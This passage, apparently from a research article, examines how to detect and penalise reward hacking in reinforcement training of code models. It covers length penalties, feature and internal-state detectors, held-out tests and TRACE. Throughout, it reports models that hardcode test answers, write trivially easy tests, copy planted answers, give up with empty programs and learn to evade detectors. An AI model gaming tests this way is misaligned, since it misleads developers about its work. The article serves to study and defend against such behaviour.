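The weight of 0.5 had almost no effect, although the detector gave the shortcuts an average score of 0.88. When five of these runs continued to step 240, the share of shortcuts rose to 95%. With a weight of 1, a shortcut also ranked slightly above a failure. Six runs with this weight continued to step 360, and the shortcuts had disappeared by the last hundred steps. The outcome therefore doesn't depend only on whether a shortcut ranks above a failure. The shortcuts may have disappeared because their reward was much smaller than the 0.99 the model could earn from an honest pass on problems with correct tests.

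Within 120 steps, stronger penalties (weights of 2 or 10) reduced shortcuts from 82–91% of passing programs to 1–5%, depending on the setting. Programs that passed the visible tests without a shortcut rose from 5–8% of all attempts to 27–32%, and more programs were correct on the hidden tests too. Results were similar for the larger Qwen3-14B, where shortcuts fell from 96% of passing programs to 4%.

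These penalties did not use description length, so they show what a very accurate detector can do in training, but not whether one based on description length would do the same.

### Penalties on every character

Some training runs have penalised length directly, but for other reasons. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program, which earned between 0 and 1 depending on how many of the tests it passed. They subtracted 0.002 from this reward for each character of code to discourage overly long programs. The penalty was typically between 0.2 and 1.0, for programs of 100 to 500 characters.

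This penalty can cancel the whole reward, although Farquhar and colleagues call it small. A 500-character program that passes every test earns 0, and a 600-character one earns −0.2, the same as a 100-character program that fails every test. The penalty per character is the same for every problem, whether the shortest genuine solution takes 60 characters or 600.

A penalty like this can also favour shortcuts. In *MONA*, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, such as a set in which every test had the same answer. A program that always returns this answer passes all of them. A 50-character version would lose 0.1 to the penalty, while a 300-character program that solves the problem would lose 0.6. *MONA*'s main comparison used the same reward for both training methods, so we can't tell from it whether the length penalty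 contributed to this behaviour.

Farquhar and colleagues' method prevents the model from learning to write easy tests for its own later benefit. They note that the method does not stop the model from hard-coding a table of expected outputs, because that takes only a single step. The length penalty would discourage such a table only if it were longer than a program that actually solves the task, and with ten tests it may not be.

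Jiang and colleagues also trained a model, Qwen3.5-4B, with a length penalty in an environment that rewards hardcoding. Each problem had one visible test, and the reward depended only on that test and the length of the program. The penalty was 0.003 for every 100 characters, about one sixty-seventh of the rate in *MONA*. After 120 steps, the models from seven of the ten runs passed the visible test on at least 90% of problems but passed all the tests on fewer than 2%. Two of the other runs solved no problems, and the last passed the visible test on only 8%.

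The length penalty did not prevent shortcuts here, which is unsurprising. The penalty for a 500-character program was only 0.015, and with a single visible test, a lookup table needs only one entry and is shorter than most programs that solve the task. All ten runs used the penalty, so we can't tell whether it made shortcuts slightly more common. With the addition of a strong penalty based on the model's internal states, only two of ten runs ended in shortcuts.

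### Rewarding brevity only among correct answers

A length penalty can apply only to outputs that pass, so that long honest solutions still score above failures. ZAYA1-8B's training used such a scheme alongside the compression gate to make the model's reasoning more concise. If at least two of the 16 responses to a prompt are correct, each correct one gets an adjustment between −p/2 and +p/2, where p is the share of correct responses, and the shortest gets +p/2. At the scheme's full strength, a correct response gets a reward of at least 0.5, while a wrong one gets 0. The adjustment is smaller on hard problems, ranging from −0.125 to +0.125 when four of the 16 responses are correct.

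*FrogNano* (2026) describes a coding agent with 4 billion parameters whose training used a logarithmic penalty. A successful attempt keeps its full reward of 1 up to an allowance of N tokens. Beyond that, an attempt of n tokens earns

1 − α ln(n/N),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. If α were 0.1, an attempt of twice the allowance would earn 0.93 and one of ten times the allowance would earn 0.77. It would have to be about 22,000 times as long as the allowance before it earned nothing. The training also dropped groups of attempts that all had the same result before it applied the penalty. Length was therefore never the only difference that the model learned from.

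Both schemes protect honest solutions, but they would be weak against lookup tables, because a table that passes the tests counts as a success. A table longer than the honest solution loses a little reward but still ranks well above a failure, and a shorter one, which is usual with only a few tests, ranks above the honest solution. In the ZAYA1-8B scheme, a short table could also become the standard that honest responses are compared with, which would lower their reward. Both schemes count the length of the model's reasoning as well as its answer, so the size of the program may make little difference.

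*IR4RL* (2026) tested a length penalty on the task of writing drawing code that reproduces an image. The penalty applies to code that is too long compared with the known correct code. A moderate penalty made the programs shorter and improved several measures of how closely the drawings matched the images. However, much of the extra length was waste, because the untrained model often padded its programs with repeated commands that did nothing for the drawing. Removing such commands is easier than replacing a lookup table with a rule. *IR4RL*'s proposed method, which has no length penalty and needs no reference code, gave better drawings than every penalty setting, including one that produced shorter programs.

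### Penalising copied answers

Jiang and colleagues also used their program features, a rough stand-in for conditional description length, as a penalty. The table compares penalties with a weight of 10. Passing programs are those that pass the visible tests, and the last column gives honest passes as a share of all attempts.

| Detector behind the penalty | Shortcuts among passing programs, steps 20–120 | Steps 140–240 | Honest passes, steps 140–240 |
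|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | – | – |
| Seven program features | 10.5% | 4.7% | 32.4% |
| Program features and test-file edits | 2.5% | 1.2% | 33.3% |
| Internal states | 1.5% | 0.5% | 24.5% |

The combined detector seems much better than the seven program features alone, but its test-file edit features can't explain this, because the tests were read-only. Both detectors therefore distinguished programs using the same seven features and differed only in how they weighted them. Their results also varied between runs. The 95% interval for the first 120 steps is 2.3% to 24.7% for the seven features and 1.5% to 3.5% for the combined detector, so the true difference could be small.

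A penalty based on seven simple features of the program, including its length, removed most of the shortcuts and kept working for 240 steps, probably because copied answers are hard to hide. A detector based on the program's words lost its accuracy under training. Conditional description length also relies on copied text, so it might keep working about as well as the program features, but this is only an analogy. No run used program length alone or left it out.

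### When giving up earns more

A strong penalty can also teach a model to stop answering. Jiang and colleagues saw this with another detector, which reads the model's internal states when the model is shown its finished program and asked whether it responded truthfully. A penalty based on this detector, with a weight of 10, at first suppressed shortcuts about as well as the other penalties. Ten runs then continued to step 360.

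| Training step | Honest passes | Attempts with an empty program |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 18% | 41% |
| 240 | 7% | 74% |
| 360 | 2% | 90% |

The detector rarely misclassified an honest program as a shortcut. Late in the first 120 steps, only 2.9% of the honest programs that passed scored above 0.5. But the average score of honest programs that passed was about 0.2, and multiplying it by a weight of 10 gave a penalty of about 2, twice the reward for passing. Jiang and colleagues say the spread of empty programs is consistent with a penalty that exceeds the reward. A detector that is accurate at its threshold can therefore still harm training when the penalty is based on its raw scores.

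Two changes reduced the problem. Retraining the detector on more complete labels kept honest passes at 26% over the last hundred steps. Subtracting only the part of the score above 0.5 kept them at 17%, compared with 6% for the original penalty, but about 5% of the passing programs were shortcuts under this change. A similar threshold would suit a length detector because it would leave programs of ordinary length unpenalised.

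A high penalty on honest programs is not always harmful. On programs from another training run, the seven-feature detector gave honest passing programs an average score of 0.34, which would mean a penalty of 3.4 at a weight of 10. Yet honest passes stayed above 30% when that detector provided the penalty. Failed attempts may have had similar scores, so the penalty would lower the rewards for honest passes and failed attempts without changing which was higher.

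A length penalty can reward a model for writing an empty program, because that is the shortest possible output. This risk is greatest when all the attempts at a problem fail. Many training methods subtract the group's average reward from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four failed attempts lose 0.02 for their length and four others lose 0.04. The average is −0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the shorter failures get +1 and the longer ones −1. Without a penalty, a group of four passes and four failures would get the same scores. So on problems the model can't solve yet, even a tiny length penalty pushes it towards short failures as strongly as the reward for passing pushes it towards correct answers on other problems.

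### What detection errors cost

A developer can also drop flagged outputs from the batch so that the model learns nothing from them. A gate like the one in ZAYA1-8B instead keeps them in the batch with a reward of zero, a difference that matters when the detector makes mistakes.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. One is an honest pass, three are shortcuts that pass and four are failures. The detector flags two of the three shortcuts. The table shows how strongly training encourages or discourages each kind of output, measured as its reward minus the average reward of all eight. The last column assumes that the detector also flags the honest pass.

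| Treatment of flagged outputs | All three shortcuts together | Honest pass | Honest pass, wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| Dropped from the batch | +0.67 | +0.67 | 0 |
| Reward set to zero | +0.25 | +0.75 | −0.13 |
| Penalty of 2 | −1.00 | +1.00 | −0.75 |

With screening, training still favours shortcuts overall, but less strongly. It reinforces the missed shortcut more than before, at +0.67 instead of +0.50, because the average reward no longer includes the two that the detector caught. Only the penalty makes shortcuts less likely overall, because its effect on the two caught shortcuts outweighs the reinforcement of the missed one. A detector that misses a third of shortcuts can therefore still suppress them if the penalty is large enough.

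If the detector wrongly flags a legitimate solution, screening keeps the model from learning from it, while the penalty trains the model to avoid it. Random false alarms would mostly slow learning, but a length detector's would fall on the same tasks each time, such as those that need a tax schedule or a long list of exceptions. The penalty would then steadily train the model away from correct solutions to those tasks, and screening would remove those solutions from its training data.

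The model can also learn from which outputs lose reward. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* found that detectors which give the model more learning signal suppress reward hacking better, but that models evade them more often.

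## What does description length add to tests on new inputs?

A lookup table covers only the inputs it lists, so the direct way to catch one is to run it on new inputs. The main objection to a length detector is that this test measures generalisation directly, whereas length only predicts it.

According to Zhao and colleagues, the agent in SpecBench made its memorised "compiler" by running the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and storing the results in a 2,900-line table. The table scored 97% on the visible tests and 0% on the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which scored 53% on the visible tests and 43% on the held-out ones. A preference for shorter programs would have selected the table, as the search did using the visible score. Only the held-out tests ranked the genuine compiler higher.

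A small number of new inputs will usually expose a lookup table. If half of all new trains go east, a table that labels every new train as not eastbound has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting ten random ones right. When the answers are large numbers, one or two new inputs are usually enough.

### What each test needs

| | Held-out cases | Renamed cases | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | Correct answers for new inputs | A change to the input with a known effect on the answer | The likely size of an honest solution |
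| Cost per output | One run for each new input | One more run of the same cases | About a millisecond, with no run |
| Misses | Shortcuts that happen to be right on the new cases | Tables that describe their cases instead of naming them | Small tables and shortcuts of fixed length |
| Wrongly flags | Honest programs with a bug, and correct ones if a test is wrong | Correct answers, if the change has some unexpected effect | Long honest solutions |

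Correct answers are easy to get for the train puzzles because the generator can label any number of new trains. Getting them takes far more work when a task has no known solution. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models for competitive programming on synthetic tasks of this kind. For each task, language models wrote several candidate solutions, and the most common output for each test input became the expected answer. On real problems with known answers, a vote among eight solutions was right for 94.7% of tests, and using sixteen raised this only to 95.1%. Building the set of 200,000 tasks took 1.6 million candidate solutions and about 24 million program runs, or 120 runs per task.

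When a program has to pass every test, a few wrong expected answers can make it fail even if it is correct. If 5.3% of expected answers are wrong and the errors are independent, a correct program fails at least one of ten tests 42% of the time. Wrong answers probably cluster in the same tasks, which would lower this figure, but a single failure is still weak evidence of a shortcut. Zhang repeated the training experiment with two more model families, checked the rewarded programs that failed the larger test set, and confirmed that between 45% and 63% of them were wrong, depending on the family.

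An honest program can also fail a correct test. Among the coding agents' solutions, Gabor and colleagues found 14 that passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were reward hacking, three were heuristics and four were honest attempts. The honest attempts each failed only one held-out test, three because they were too slow and one because it missed an edge case. A lookup table usually fails nearly all the held-out tests, so the number of failures is more informative than whether there were any. The difference in failures is smaller for yes-or-no answers, because a table's default answer will be right on many new cases.

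Held-out tests also miss some shortcuts. Three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions passed every held-out test because the problem's test cases were poorly distributed. On the problems with faulty tests, three of the nine solutions that hardcoded answers also passed the held-out tests.

Adding tests similar to the held-out ones to the visible set does not reliably narrow the gap between visible and held-out scores. When Zhao and colleagues tried this, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for a database task but grew by 25 points for the C compiler.

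When Helff and colleagues rename the trains, the correct labels stay the same, so the test needs no new answers. Some programming tasks allow similar changes. For instance, shuffling a list doesn't change its largest number, and adding 1 to every number raises the largest by 1. A table that matches exact inputs would fail both tests. But many tasks have no such symmetry. For example, we can't work out the tax on one income from the tax on another without the tax schedule.

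A developer can also run the larger test set before training instead of on every output. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of such programs that training later rewarded on each task. A developer can use these counts to find the tasks that need better tests. This works for errors that the model already makes, but it would probably not have predicted the lists of trains that spread through the OLMo run only after step 250.

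### X-Coder's audit of 700 answers

Wu and colleagues checked by hand how often their model took shortcuts after reinforcement training. They read 700 of its answers, four for each of 175 LiveCodeBench problems. Sixty answers, or 8.6%, contained a shortcut. Of these, 56 hardcoded sample inputs and outputs, and the other four printed a constant or a similarly trivial guess.

Fifty-nine of the 60 failed all the hidden tests. The remaining one passed because it also contained a correct general algorithm. The hardcoded samples therefore added nothing to the model's benchmark score, but they could have added up to 8.6 percentage points if the benchmark had used only the sample cases.

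The hidden tests kept shortcuts from inflating the score, but they did not show which failures were shortcuts. By the paper's count, 566 answers passed and 134 failed, and shortcuts made up 44% of the failures. The resulting 81% pass rate is oddly high, since the paper's two main models score 55.8% and 63.4% on the same benchmark. At those rates, shortcuts would be only about a fifth of the failures. Either way, finding out whether a model has learned to hardcode answers still requires looking at the programs.

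We can learn much less from the audit about training, where the reward worked differently. A program that failed to compile got −2, one that compiled but passed no tests got 0, and any other got 5 times the share of tests it passed. If a task has 15 tests and two of them are samples in the prompt, a program that hardcodes those two gets 0.67, while an honest attempt that passes none gets 0. Hardcoding can therefore increase the reward during training even though it never improves the benchmark score. Wu and colleagues mention that the model occasionally exploited edge cases for partial reward late in training, but they did not count how often. They also audited only the trained model, so we can't tell from the 8.6% whether reinforcement learning made shortcuts more common.

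Wrong answers in the tests complicate this further. Wu and colleagues point out that the same tests mark all eight attempts at a task, so an error that shifts every score equally cancels out when training compares the attempts. They acknowledge that errors affecting some solutions more than others don't cancel out. A wrong answer in a visible test is such an error, because a lookup table can reproduce it but a correct program won't.

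### How little reasoning earns the reward

A model may need very little reasoning to write a long table, because everything in the table comes from tests it has already read. This suggests looking for short reasoning instead of long output.

The truncation method that Wang and colleagues used on maths and code measures effort in this sense. They published it as TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation) at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. It plots average reward against the share of the reasoning that the model keeps, and the score is the area under that curve. For each maths response, the model answers five times at every cut-off point. The table gives an invented example with five cut-off points.

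| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.275 |

A high area means that the model could have earned the reward early, so most of the reasoning it wrote was unnecessary. TRACE flags a response if its area is above the average for the model before reinforcement training. Like description length, TRACE needs a baseline, and its baseline is too high if the model already took shortcuts before that training. Long-winded reasoning on easy problems can also raise the area even when the model isn't cheating.

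Description length and TRACE can fail on different outputs. A table of three answers is too short for a length detector to flag, but TRACE may still flag it because the model may need very little reasoning to write it. TRACE can't score a model that writes no reasoning, as happened with the smallest model when any program containing "else" passed, but a length detector can still measure the program.

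Total reasoning length cannot replace TRACE, because GPT-5 mini listed trains more often when it reasoned for longer. What counts as short effort also depends on the task. The attempted exploits in *SWE-Marathon* took fewer tokens than honest work, but several still needed 30 to 40 steps or more.

TRACE did less well in a later study of gradient fingerprints by Wang and colleagues, whose team shares one author with the TRACE paper. Its F1 scores were about 0.6 on logic and code. On maths problems early in training, it scored at most 0.53, compared with nearly 1 on maths in the original paper. The original maths test began only after the cheating model's reward had overtaken an honestly trained model's, so it probably covered a later stage of training, when the shortcut was easier to detect.

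No published test seems to apply TRACE to written lookup tables. The TRACE paper warns against using the method as a penalty, because a model would probably learn to cheat in a way that appears to need all of its reasoning. The paper does not test this.

Sometimes the output alone reveals the shortcut, and neither measure is necessary. In one small experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained on arithmetic with a checker that also accepted a particular wrong answer printed in the prompt. Within about five training steps, the model stopped calculating and copied that number. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations, detected the copying with an AUC of 0.998. Comparing the answer with the number in the prompt detected every case. The copied answers were only a few tokens long, so a detector that looked for long outputs would have missed them.

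The experiment then required at least four lines of working, to see whether the model would learn a disguised version of the shortcut. It learned to solve the problems instead. The experiment used one very small model with one run per setting, so the result gives little idea of what a stronger model would do.

### A length flag followed by a second test

Checking length takes little enough compute to do on every output, and the doubtful cases can then be tested on new inputs. Suppose 0.9% of outputs are shortcuts, the rate that Jiang and colleagues found on read-only tests when the prompt did not invite cheating. Suppose also that a length flag catches 90% of shortcuts and wrongly flags 1% of honest outputs. Each flagged output then runs on ten new inputs and counts as a shortcut if it fails most of them. The table uses assumed rates for this second test, which catches 99% of the shortcuts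 that reach it and wrongly rejects 2% of the honest outputs.

| Stage | Shortcuts | Honest outputs | Share that are shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 90 | 9,910 | 0.9% |
| Flagged for length | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Flagged, then failed on new inputs | 80 | 2 | 98% |

More than half of the flagged outputs are honest, so a penalty based on the flag alone would fall mostly on honest outputs. Nearly all the flagged outputs that also fail the second test are shortcuts, so a penalty makes more sense after that test. The second test is well suited to correcting the flag's mistakes because a long but correct program will pass on new inputs.

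The procedure needs 1,800 program runs, compared with 100,000 to test every output on ten new inputs. Testing every output would catch 89 of the 90 shortcuts, while the procedure catches 80. But it would also reject 198 honest outputs, so only 31% of the outputs it rejected would be shortcuts. These figures assume that the two tests make unrelated mistakes.

They also assume a very good length detector. In Jiang and colleagues' data, length was only slightly better than chance. If the detector caught half of the shortcuts and wrongly flagged 10% of honest outputs, it would flag 45 shortcuts and 991 honest outputs. Only 4% of the flagged outputs would be shortcuts, and the second test would have to run on more than a thousand outputs to find half of the shortcuts. The seven program features would be a much better first stage for code.

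If the second test affects the reward, the model could learn to avoid the flag by writing short tables or shortcuts of fixed length, which would never be tested on new inputs. Testing a random sample of unflagged outputs as well reduces this risk. At first, a sample of 1,000 would contain only about one of the nine missed shortcuts. But if such shortcuts spread to 5% of unflagged outputs, a sample of 100 would contain about five.

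### Where length is still useful

Description length is most useful when no new test cases are available. Suppose a model has to find a formula that fits 40 past measurements, and each new measurement takes a month in a laboratory. If the formula has a separate adjustment for every measurement, its length is a reason to suspect a lookup table before the next result arrives.

Description length can also help when compiling and testing a program takes hours, since measuring the file takes almost no time. But large software projects are where a table is most likely to be shorter than a genuine solution, as it was in SpecBench. A check for copied test outputs might have caught that table, because it stored the outputs that the visible tests expected.

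Finally, length can help choose between answers that pass every available test. In Batzoglou's logic problems, it helped when one answer was about as short as the true rule, but not when both were longer.
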